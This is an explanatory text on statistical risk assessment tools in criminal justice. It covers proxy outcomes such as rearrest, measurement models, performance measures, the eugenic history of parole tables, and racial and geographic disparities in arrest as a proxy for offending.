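# Latent constructs and proxy outcomes in risk assessment

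## Risk scores, constructs and proxy outcomes

A risk assessment tool uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a new crime, a missed court date, a medical emergency or a failure to finish school. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use these estimates to decide whom to detain, treat, tutor or investigate. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions whose courts use such tools. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the number of American defendants who receive a pretrial score at more than a million a year.

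Risk assessment in American criminal justice dates to at least the 1930s, according to *Risk Assessment*, The Appeal's explainer for lay readers. Psychologists, social workers and probation officers then relied mainly on their own judgment, and experts still testify that way. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, calls this clinical assessment and compares it with two stricter methods. In structured professional judgment, a checklist fixes the factors and the evaluator decides how much each one counts. In actuarial assessment, a formula fixes both the factors and their weights and produces a number. The formulas are mostly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, found that most deployed criminal justice instruments appear to use older statistical methods. They could identify only one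 in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

### How a tool is built

Developers begin with data on past cases, such as a spreadsheet with one row for each defendant whom a court released some years ago. Most of the columns hold features, written X, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as age or number of prior convictions. The last column holds an outcome, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. The developers fit (or "train") a model by searching for the weights on the features that best reproduce the outcomes. They then apply those weights to a new defendant, whose outcome is still unknown, to get a score. Somebody picks a cut-off above which a score counts as "high risk", and an official reads the label and makes a decision.

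The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool created by the Arnold Foundation, follows these steps with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. It uses nine factors, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the seven that count towards the score for "new criminal arrest": age at the current arrest, a pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, a failure to appear in court in the past two years, and a prior sentence to incarceration. Each factor carries points, and the total converts to a scale from 1 to 6. A separate total for violent arrest converts to a yes-or-no "violence flag". Each local court system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge can decide otherwise.

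A low cut-off for high risk, such as a 20% chance of a new arrest rather than 45%, identifies more of the people who will be arrested again but also wrongly flags more of those who will not. No calculation can settle where the cut-off should go, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a normative one about which kind of error a court would rather make.

### Four things called "risk"

A judge deciding whether to release or detain a 24-year-old man before trial wants to know whether he will commit another crime. This is the construct, written Y*, a property that no dataset contains and that somebody has to infer. Reoffending is a concrete event, but no file lists every offence, so a risk score's developer can no more observe it directly than an abstraction like dangerousness.

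The files do contain arrests. Rearrest within two years is the proxy outcome, written Y, and it becomes the model's target because it is available in the data. The notation follows *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which gives similar pairs of constructs and proxies from other fields: creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and supervisors' reviews, medical need and the cost of care. When a proxy captures its construct imperfectly, Liu and colleagues call this a "proxy-construct mismatch".

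The formula gives this man a score, S, of, say, 60%. This is an estimate of how often people with his recorded features are arrested again within two years. Because 60% is above the cut-off, he is placed in the "high risk" category, and the judge usually sees that category rather than the score.

The category can mislead even when the score is sound. The US federal pretrial tool sorts people into five levels, and The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of those in the top level face a new charge while on release, although a reader might take that level to mean a chance of 80% or more. The proxy can also differ from the outcome specified in law. Slobogin points out that some statutes require a risk of a "violent act" or of "substantial bodily harm", while many actuarial instruments use data about crime of any type, or count simple assaults as violence. Many also use follow-up periods of several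 years, although pretrial detention is usually much shorter. For our defendant, a forecast of any arrest in the next two years is of little use in judging the risk of violence in the next three months.

Specialists also blur the distinction between proxy outcomes and the constructs they stand for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi first define Y as rearrest, failure to appear or new conviction, but some pages later they use the same letter for the construct when they discuss the gap between recorded crimes and "the real Y".

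### Proxies as measurement models

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought to computer science a vocabulary that psychologists and political scientists have long used for this problem. They define a construct as an abstraction that describes something of theoretical interest, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or risk of recidivism. Researchers operationalize a construct by choosing how to measure it. They represent it by a latent variable, which appears in the equations but not in the data, and then write down a measurement model, which describes statistically how the latent variable relates to things they can observe.

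They start with height, where hardly anyone would think a model necessary. Let h be a person's true height and ĥₙ the nth reading from a ruler. Then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors are as often too high as too low, they cancel, and the average of many readings converges on h. This is an assumption about rulers, and it fails for other sources. Suppose the readings come from dating websites. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that men and women both overstate their height there, and that men do so more often and by more. These errors do not cancel. They lean one way, they lean further for one group than for the other, and collecting another million profiles would leave both problems where they were. Some choices come even before the error term. Somebody has to decide whether shoes count, and whether standing height is the right quantity at all for a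 person who uses a wheelchair.

Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because it can't be observed directly. The simplest approach is to use income, which relies on two implicit models. The measurement model is s = i, meaning that status (s) equals true income (i). The error model is î = i, meaning that measured income (î) equals true income, with no mistakes in the records. Together they give s = î, so the researcher can use recorded income as status. The researcher could instead assume that income rises with the square of status, or varies randomly around it.

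An artist with a large fortune and a small income violates the assumption that s = i, and better payroll data would not help. The British benefits system Universal Credit violated the assumption that î = i by adding up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. A better model of income would have fixed this error.

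A developer who trains a model on rearrest and describes its output as the risk of reoffending has assumed that Y* = Y, meaning that police arrest everyone who reoffends and nobody who does not. Probably no developer believes this, but describing the output this way relies on the assumption even if nobody writes it down, which is why Guerdan and colleagues call the adoption of a recorded label a "de facto" measurement model. A hospital that ranks patients' needs by their costs makes the same kind of assumption.

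Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a tool into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses a proxy for Y*. In the prediction step, the developer fits a formula that predicts this proxy from X. Developers routinely test prediction by holding back some past cases, predicting their outcomes and counting the mistakes. They cannot test measurement this way, because the held-back cases do not contain Y* either. They need other kinds of evidence, such as whether the scores also track other plausible measures of the same construct. The usual performance figures cover only the prediction step, so problems with the proxy are easy to overlook.

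### Performance measures

Suppose a tool has scored 1,000 released defendants and two years have passed. The numbers below are invented, though the 30% share with a new arrest is close to the 29.3% that APPR reports for arrests before trial in Pierce County, which uses the PSA. Only the 200 people with a score of 60% count as "high risk".

| Score (S) | People | New arrest (Y = 1) | No new arrest (Y = 0) |
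|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| 60% (high risk) | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed rates. Of the 200 people with a score of 60%, 120 had a new arrest, which is 60%, and the other rows match in the same way, so this tool is perfectly calibrated. Researchers check this less often than one would expect. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies and found calibration figures in two. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for sexual offending, and in them the tool predicted 1.9 and 1.3 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. (The word has a second use. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if it corresponds to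 the same rate of recidivism in every racial group.)

The next measures depend on the cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had flagged as high risk, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom it had flagged, 80 of 700, or about 11%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, 120 of 200, or 60%. PPV is easy to confuse with the true positive rate. Even Slobogin, writing for courts, defines the true positive rate as "the rate at which people designated high risk recidivate", which is the definition of PPV. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would raise the true positive rate to 90%, but it would also raise the false positive rate to 61% and reduce the PPV to 39%.

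The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without. The person with the new arrest scores higher in 114,900 of them and ties in 70,200, which gives an AUC of 0.71. Real tools do about as well or somewhat worse. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75.

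A respectable AUC does not show how often a flag is right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all people who have the outcome. Pollanen works with the likelihood ratio (LR), the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If π is the base rate, then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × π / (1 − π)

In the table, LR is 3.5 and π is 0.3, so the right-hand side is 1.5, which again gives a PPV of 60%. If the outcome is instead a new arrest for a violent felony, with a base rate of 3%, the same LR gives a PPV of about 10%, so about nine flags in ten are wrong. A PPV of 50% at that base rate would require an LR of about 32, but Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6.

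All of these figures come from the arrest columns. If 60% of the people in every row had in fact reoffended, and police had caught all of the reoffenders in the bottom row, half of those in the middle row and one in six of those in the top row, the arrest columns would look exactly as they do now. The tool would still be perfectly calibrated for arrest, with a PPV of 60% and an AUC of 0.71. Yet it would be worthless as a guide to reoffending, with an AUC of 0.5, because its scores would reflect only the chance of getting caught. Real tools presumably lie somewhere between this extreme example and a perfect match between arrest and reoffending, but the table doesn't show where.

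Published validation results have the same limit, because the outcomes in the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed are mostly arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison. The range of 0.57 to 0.75 therefore describes how well the tools predict entries in official records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes treating a proxy as if it were Y* as common but brittle, since the result can depend heavily on which proxy the developer chose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court. This removes one source of error, since courts record who missed a hearing however many officers are on patrol. But a judge assessing flight risk wants to know who will flee, and according to The Appeal, most people who miss court are not trying to escape it. Some are homeless,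 some have no childcare, and some forgot the date.

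## How dangerousness is turned into a data field

Arrests and missed hearings are dated events. Laws that let the state confine people for what they might do next often refer instead to "dangerous" people, and they have used that word to mean different things. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) quotes a 1939 Minnesota statute that allowed the state to institutionalize people before they had committed any crime. It covered anyone whose emotional instability, impulsiveness or lack of "customary standards of good judgment" made him irresponsible in sexual matters and "thereby dangerous to other persons". A professor of neuropsychiatry wrote to the governor's committee on the subject that most observers thought such people were "constitutionally psychopathic", and he included homosexuals and transvestites among them. The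 statute treated dangerousness as part of a person's make-up and did not require anyone to predict a particular act.

The Texas death penalty law that the US Supreme Court upheld in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976) required jurors to decide whether there was a probability that the defendant would commit violent crimes and so remain a threat to society. The law did not specify how high that probability had to be or what period it covered. The Court defended such predictions as "an essential element" of many criminal justice decisions.

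For much of the twentieth century, clinicians made these forecasts for parole boards. As Eaglin (2017) describes in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, a psychologist would interview the prisoner, asking whatever questions seemed useful, and give an opinion on whether he would reoffend.

### The first parole tables

The first proposal to replace this kind of judgment with arithmetic came in 1923. Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, had compared men who succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who failed. He concluded that none of the sixty-odd facts in the parole board's files would help it choose between them. Hornell Hart, a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied the same year that Warner had skipped the statistical tests, and that the board could halve its rate of parole violations by using those same facts. He suggested giving each prisoner a "prognostic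 score". In his example, a man called Will Smith has 21 points, and 80% of earlier parolees with about 21 points had violated parole. Stevenson and Cox call this the birth of statistical risk assessment in criminal justice, and modern scores work in the same way.

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built the first table that a parole system adopted. In 1926 prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison killed a deputy warden, and police searching the dead man's office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission, and Burgess's table was part of its report. The table gave equal weight to 21 factors. Some were plain file entries, such as age and work record, but others were judgments about character, such as whether a prisoner's "social type" was hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well.

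Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, at Harvard, traced 500 men who had left the Massachusetts Reformatory and reported that 80% had failed. They counted any continued conduct they considered delinquent as failure, even when the man had not lost his parole over it and, in some cases, when it was no crime. The figure caused an outcry among prison officials. Sheldon Glueck later proposed tribunals of psychiatrists and other medical experts that could hold "manifestly dangerous individuals" for life if necessary. If the couple had counted only new convictions, the failure rate would presumably have been lower and the case for such tribunals weaker.

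Later researchers argued about how many factors to use and how to weight them. Hardly anyone asked what the scores were supposed to measure, and Stevenson and Cox think the answer seemed obvious. Eugenic criminology, then widely accepted, divided offenders into "normals" who could reform and born criminals who could not, and a parole table ranked prisoners between the two. The evidence for this reading is good for the Gluecks, who wrote that some people had "inadequate biologic equipment" for living within the law. It is more circumstantial for Burgess. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and nearly all his factors described a man as he was when he was sentenced, so the table could barely reflect how he changed in prison. But a forecaster with no theory of crime might have chosen the same factors because they were in the files. And Ferris Laune, who ran Burgess's table as the first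 actuary in the Illinois prisons and belonged to the same society, wanted to measure prisoners' attitudes because attitudes change.

### A trait or a probability

An algorithm might rate someone at "high risk of new criminal activity", meaning a 45% chance of arrest within a year. Stevenson and Cox ask whether the phrase describes the person or his situation. A starving man left alone with someone else's food is at high risk of stealing it. A habitual thief might be just as likely to steal it, but a meal would eliminate only the starving man's risk.

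A risk score alone doesn't show whether the risk comes from a person's fixed disposition or his circumstances, because the features behind it usually mix facts about him, such as age, with facts about his surroundings, such as unemployment. The difference matters to a judge because detention may look like a reasonable response to a fixed disposition, while a bed or a job might remove a risk that comes from circumstances.

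It isn't clear that "dangerousness" names any single property, and psychologists have argued for a century about whether a property must exist before anyone can validly measure it. Reoffending doesn't raise this problem because it is a concrete event.

Many psychologists have reasoned from successful prediction to a real trait. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who judged pitch accurately also tended to judge brightness and weight accurately, and he inferred that a general intelligence explained all three. Robert McCrae and Oliver John argued similarly for the five-factor model of personality in 1992, since they could not see how "cognitive fictions" would explain what happens in people's lives. Denny Borsboom and colleagues stated in 2004 that a test can be valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists. On this view, a psychologist who reports a man's dangerousness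 must give the court evidence of some property in him, and a good record of predicting violence would be part of that evidence.

The opposing view comes largely from educational testing, where people have to decide whether to use a test long before there is a settled theory of what its scores reflect. Michael Kane defines validity as how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American profession's joint rulebook, accordingly rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" unless a purpose is stated. Lorrie Shepard's example is the admission test for American medical schools. If students replace humanities courses with science courses to raise their scores, the test may become worse at identifying good medical students even though its questions haven't changed. Kane's approach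 can explain this as a fall in the test's validity for admissions. Someone who defines validity as a fixed relation between a score and a real ability has to explain how students' choice of courses changed that relation, or conclude that the test was never valid.

Realists such as Borsboom and Keith Markus worry that if a test can be valid without measuring anything true, measurement no longer produces knowledge. Shepard answers that lawmakers and courts already understand validity as fitness for a purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer's use of intelligence tests, reasoning that a test must measure the person for the job, not in the abstract.

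Accurate prediction of arrests is weak evidence that a score measures a trait of dangerousness, because lasting circumstances can also make arrests predictable. The hungry man would predictably keep stealing for as long as nobody fed him, and homelessness or heavy policing can last long enough to have a similar effect on arrests. Kane's approach avoids mistaking prediction for evidence of a trait, but it gives a court less than it may want. A score can forecast arrests well enough to plan supervision without showing that the people with the highest scores are dangerous, so detaining them would need a separate argument.

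### Filling in the column

A developer records dangerousness as a yes or a no for each person, so someone has to decide what counts as a yes, how long to wait for it and whose records to use. Eaglin compared these decisions across several sentencing tools, including COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe; the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), from the University of Cincinnati; the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), from Canadian researchers; and a tool that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission was still finishing when she wrote.

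| Tool | What counts as a yes | Period | People in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general recidivism | Any new arrest, felony or misdemeanour | About 2 years | 30,000 pre-sentence and probation intake cases |
| ORAS, community supervision | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year | 681 adults facing charges and referred to probation |
| Pennsylvania | New arrest; for people sentenced to prison, also reincarceration for a technical violation | 3 years | 41,563 people from 4 of the state's 67 counties |
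| VRAG | New charge for a violent offence, or a comparable act inside an institution | 5 years | Two Canadian studies |

Under the COMPAS definition, an arrest for shoplifting counts as a yes, just as an arrest for armed robbery does, even if the prosecutor drops the charges the next morning. Northpointe also has a separate scale for violent recidivism. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* uses rearrest within two years as its outcome for COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, but calls the choice debatable and declines to recommend it for building models.

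The VRAG's definition is narrower, but it also departs from what most people would call violence. Its developers counted assaults without physical contact. They also classed some people as violent recidivists because a research assistant read their file and thought an incident in an institution would have led to charges outside.

Some developers explained their choice of outcome. The Ohio team considered convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules, but chose arrest largely because waiting for later stages of a case would have lengthened the study. It also argued that arrests relate to public safety. The VRAG's developers preferred charges to convictions because they thought charges involved less measurement error. Eaglin found no explanation from Northpointe or Pennsylvania's commission.

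Developers also have a statistical reason to prefer a broad outcome. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that rearrests for violence are rare, which makes it hard to train a model on them. In a national study of released defendants, Shima Baradaran and Frank McIntyre found that police rearrested 16% for any offence and 1.9% for a violent felony. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 files has 160 rearrests to train on, only 19 of them for violent felonies. Counting every arrest makes the model easier to fit but moves the target further from the harm that most worries a judge.

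The choice of period changes the numbers just as much. If a man has a constant 2% chance of arrest in any month in which he has not yet been arrested, his chance of at least one arrest in n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 6% over three months, 22% over one year, 38% over two years and 70% over five. (Real people's monthly chance changes over time, so this is only an illustration.) A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the same man's "risk". Scores from a one-year tool and a five-year tool therefore can't be meaningfully compared until they are converted to the same period.

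A tool's scores also depend on where the people in the developer's files lived, because police practice differs from place to place. The Ohio study drew on 14 of the state's 88 counties, chosen for geographic variety. Pennsylvania's developers used data from only four counties, including Philadelphia. If police in a mountain county arrest people less readily than police in Philadelphia, people with the same features will be arrested less often there, and the scores will be too high for that county.

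Researchers have to interpret even the records before a model can use them. Eaglin imagines a file on a 27-year-old who has supposedly just completed a 100-year sentence for armed robbery. One researcher may correct the sentence to ten years, another to one year, and a third may discard the case. A single file hardly matters, but outsiders cannot tell how many such decisions went into a dataset unless the developers disclose them.

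### From a percentage to a name

The model produces a number, which most tools convert into a label such as "high risk". Eaglin suggests that developers do this partly because lay readers find probabilities awkward, while judges have long been used to such labels. The cut-offs determine whether a 10% chance of arrest counts as low, medium or high risk, and in her view developers who set them are deciding how much risk society should accept without intervening.

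The violence flag in the PSA, the pretrial tool whose points the previous section described, has only two bands. It concerns "new violent criminal activity", which in practice means an arrest for a violent offence while the defendant is awaiting trial. Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods report in *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that between 8.6% and 11% of flagged defendants were rearrested on a violent charge within six months of release, and that 89% to 91% were not. Some of those not rearrested on a violent charge may have committed violence that never led to an arrest, and police may have arrested others for something else, so the figures don't show that 90% of flagged people were harmless.

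The flag may still be useful for separating people by risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 150 of 1,000 released defendants have the flag. Police arrest 15 of those 150 for violence (10%) and 25 of the other 850 (2.9%). Flagged defendants are therefore more than three times as likely to be arrested for violence, and a statistician could fairly call them the higher-risk group.

A judge who reads "high risk of violence" on a form may take "high" as a description of this defendant, perhaps as someone who will more likely than not hurt somebody, when it is a comparison with other defendants. If she detains everyone with the flag, she prevents at most 15 of the 40 violent arrests and jails 135 people who would not have had one. The other 25 violent arrests are of people without the flag. All of this can happen even when the arithmetic and the arrest records are correct.

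The form could instead read "about 10 in 100 people like this are arrested for violence within six months". The judge would then have to consider what probability of a future crime, if any, justifies locking someone up, a question the legal scholar Sandra Mayson has asked about pretrial detention.

### Who settles the definition

Eaglin argues that developers are making sentencing policy when they answer these questions. American lawyers have long disagreed, for example, about whether a judge may increase a sentence because of conduct that never led to a conviction, and states differ on it. Training a tool on arrests settles that dispute one way, because an arrest counts as recidivism whether or not a conviction followed. Many sentencing systems also restrict which facts about a defendant's background a judge may weigh, but Eaglin found no reference to those restrictions in the development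 documents she examined. A mandatory minimum sentence involves policy choices too, but anyone can read the statute and object to it, whereas the choices in a risk score are buried in technical reports, if such reports exist. She wants the public involved in building the tools, and her argument does not depend on abolishing them.

One could object that judges relying on intuition also have some idea of what counts as reoffending and how much risk is too much, but never write it down. Despite their account of where the tools came from, Stevenson and Cox accept that statistical prediction is not necessarily worse than a judge's guess. Local courts also choose the release conditions for each PSA score. But someone else has already decided that the score predicts arrests, so Eaglin's complaint about the outcome still stands.

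How such decisions are made is easier to see in business than in criminal justice, because a researcher has watched a company make one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads.

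At first, nobody could say what made a lead good. Some staff thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, so the task was to match people to dealers. This required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, but the company had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. Then the business analysts pointed out that approval became much more likely above a score of 500. The data scientists no longer had to reconcile all the ranges, and a good lead became a person with a credit score above 500.

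Even this did not work. Too many people on both sides of the line fell between 476 and 525, and the best models sorted them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project two months later. One of the analysts, explaining the failure, talked about how hard it was to tell one kind of bad credit from another but left out how hard it was to say what made a lead good.

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies and show that replacing one proxy could change who benefited. Matching would have sent nearly everyone to some dealer, but it would have followed any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked, but people below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer. The staff never explicitly discussed that question, and the choice depended on data,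 cost and the client's wishes.

This was a single failed project about car loans, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in the company's other work. Something similar seems to have happened in Ohio, where the team preferred arrests largely because later outcomes would have taken longer to collect. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found the same habits in interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. The interviewees weighed an outcome's validity against its simplicity, its cost, how well they could predict it and whether it would work at other sites. Some borrowed a target from earlier projects. One suggested predicting whether university applicants would reach a grade average of 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.

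The sample is small, came from the researchers' own professional networks, and includes nobody who builds tools for courts. One interviewee accepted an imperfect measure for a maths tutoring product because little was at stake, and said he might be stricter elsewhere, so developers of sentencing tools may well be more careful. But several interviewees had firm minimums for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead, whereas the interviewees were willing to compromise on validity. Guerdan and colleagues think the likely reason is that accuracy can be expressed as a single number, while judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence.

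## What arrest records say about offending

COMPAS, the Ohio tool and Pennsylvania's tool all count a new arrest as a new offence. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends on victims, witnesses and police officers, and the developer of a risk score has no influence over any of them.

Suppose a man on pretrial release punches an acquaintance outside a bar. The punch will count as a new offense in a developer's data only if someone reports it to the police or an officer sees it, the police establish who threw it, and an officer decides to arrest him rather than issue a citation or an informal warning. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, draw this process as a funnel, with all crime at the top and arrests, convictions and prison sentences further down.

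### From offence to arrest

The detection rate is the probability that an offence appears in the record. For arrests it is the product of three steps:

detection rate = P(police learn of the offence) × P(they identify the offender, once they know of it) × P(they arrest him, once they have identified him)

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey of US crime victims, which found that police heard about only two in five violent incidents in 2019. Among crimes known to police in FBI data from 16 states, the researchers found arrests for 58% of murders, 50% of assaults, 24% of rapes and 24% of robberies. If the two-in-five figure holds for assaults in those states, police make an arrest for roughly one assault in five (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

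A victim who knows the attacker can give the police a name. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the odds of an arrest for robbery are less than half as high when the robber is a stranger. Some jurisdictions also require police to make an arrest once somebody reports violence by a partner. Police departments differ in what they record, and the FBI data apparently leave out reports that a department has judged "unfounded".

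Some people are arrested for offences that someone else committed or that never happened. Fogliato and colleagues point to evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of the total even for the most serious crimes, but the FBI data do not identify them. Jones, Liell and Fisher (2022), in *The validity of reconviction as a proxy measure for re-offending*, note that some people are falsely convicted and that some offenders are good at not getting caught.

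The tools predict whether police will arrest a person at least once. Someone who offends repeatedly can be arrested for any of those offences, so a low detection rate does less damage than one might expect. If each offence carries the same independent chance d of an arrest, someone who commits k offences has a chance of 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ of at least one arrest. With d at 20%, that chance is 20% for one offence, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Arrest records therefore identify persistent offenders much better than occasional ones.

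The calculation assumes that everyone has the same risk of arrest per offence, but criminologists have found that the risk varies. According to the research that Fogliato and colleagues review, a small group of people commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each. If that chance is 1% per crime, someone who commits 100 crimes has a 63% chance of at least one arrest, which is slightly lower than the chance for the man above who commits five assaults.

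### Offences that police go looking for

Police discover drug possession and drink-driving mostly by stopping people, rather than from reports. The number of arrests for these offences therefore depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop.

*An unjust burden*, a brief on racial disparities in American criminal justice, notes that Black and White people use drugs at similar rates but that police arrest Black people for drug offences much more often. Zilka and colleagues used national survey data from 1992 to 2019 on drug use, drug selling and drink-driving to calculate what share of people who admitted an offence in the past year had also been arrested. Among men, the share was higher for Black and Hispanic respondents than for White ones. For drug use, it was very low in every group, so nearly all of this offending is missing from police records.

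Survey respondents may hide their offences, and the sample leaves out prisoners and some of the very poor. But underreporting could explain the whole gap only if groups hid their offences at quite different rates, and the survey's findings agree with other research on drug and traffic enforcement.

If two men use the same drug equally often, one on a street with regular police stops and the other in a quiet suburb, the first is more likely to be arrested. A tool that counts any arrest as recidivism is therefore more likely to label him a recidivist, and a model trained on many such pairs will learn to give higher scores to people with his features. Removing race from the features does not prevent this, because the features still include prior arrests, which came from the same stops.

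How often a given kind of person is arrested also changes over time. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) followed several birth cohorts of children and predicted arrests between the ages of 17 and 24. Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist and one of its authors, wrote in Vital City that models trained on people born in the 1980s overpredicted arrests among people born in the mid-1990s by more than 50%. Arrests had fallen most among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youths. Less crime or fewer arrests per crime could explain such a fall, and a developer who has only the arrest records cannot distinguish between the two.

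### Violence in sixteen states

Because of the problems with drug arrests, many researchers test tools against arrests for violence instead. Violent crimes usually have a victim who can call the police, and officers have less freedom to let an attacker go. Fogliato and colleagues examined whether these arrests are as dependable as people assume.

They used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police departments report each incident they know about to the FBI, whether or not anyone was caught. The data covered 2007 to 2016 and came from the 16 states that reported all their crime this way in 2014. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three-quarters of which were simple assaults, attacks without a weapon or serious injury.

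| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, White offenders | Average gap within states (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% | 6 points |

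Across all five offences, police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. This is the reverse of the pattern for drugs, and Fogliato and colleagues call it counterintuitive. When offenders are compared within the same state, the gap nearly disappears for murder and rape and shrinks for robbery and assault.

Police were also less likely to arrest an offender of either race for simple assault if the victim was Black. When the victim was White, they arrested 58% of White offenders and 49% of Black offenders, compared with 47% and 42% when the victim was Black.

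These are probably upper limits on the true detection rates, since the data include only incidents that police knew about. The data also count most Hispanic people as White, so the comparison is not strictly between Black and non-Hispanic White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues left out cases that police had closed without an arrest for reasons outside their control, such as the offender's death or a prosecutor's refusal to proceed. About a fifth of the rapes were such cases.

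### Memphis and Nashville

Most of the gap comes from where the offences happened. The data include about 500,000 simple assaults in Tennessee, where the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

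Two cities can each arrest Black and White offenders at the same rate and still show a racial gap when their data are combined. As a simplified example, suppose Memphis and Nashville each had 1,000 simple assaults, and Memphis arrested 26% of offenders of each race while Nashville arrested 54%. Memphis would arrest 231 of its 890 Black offenders and Nashville 308 of its 570, which is 37% overall. The same calculation for White offenders, 110 in Memphis and 430 in Nashville, gives 48%. In the real data, the gap across the two areas was 15 points. Memphis alone accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender but only 5% of those with a White one.

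Detroit has the same effect on Michigan. Its police made arrests in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and the city had 36% of Michigan's incidents with Black offenders and 2% of those with White offenders. In South Carolina, the big cities do not stand out, but police agencies where more of the offenders were Black still tended to have lower arrest rates.

States differed even more than cities. Police made arrests in fewer than 35% of simple assaults in Arkansas, but 79% in Delaware and 82% in Vermont. Differences in detectives' skill probably don't explain the whole gap. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that recording practices explain some of it, because an agency that doesn't report incidents without an arrest will appear to make an arrest in nearly every case.

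There are two other possible explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, most of whose victims are also Black. One is benign neglect, the hypothesis in criminology that police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, at least when the crime is not serious enough to attract attention. This would explain why the gap in arrest rates is large for assault and small for murder. The other is that people who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed policing, are less willing to name a suspect or give evidence.

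The data can't settle the question. Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had somewhat more officers per resident and about the same number per incident, so a simple shortage of officers doesn't seem to be the explanation. The only information on cooperation is whether police closed a case because the victim refused to take part. This was equally common across racial groups, but it doesn't count witnesses who avoid talking to police.

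### Why the regression gave no single answer

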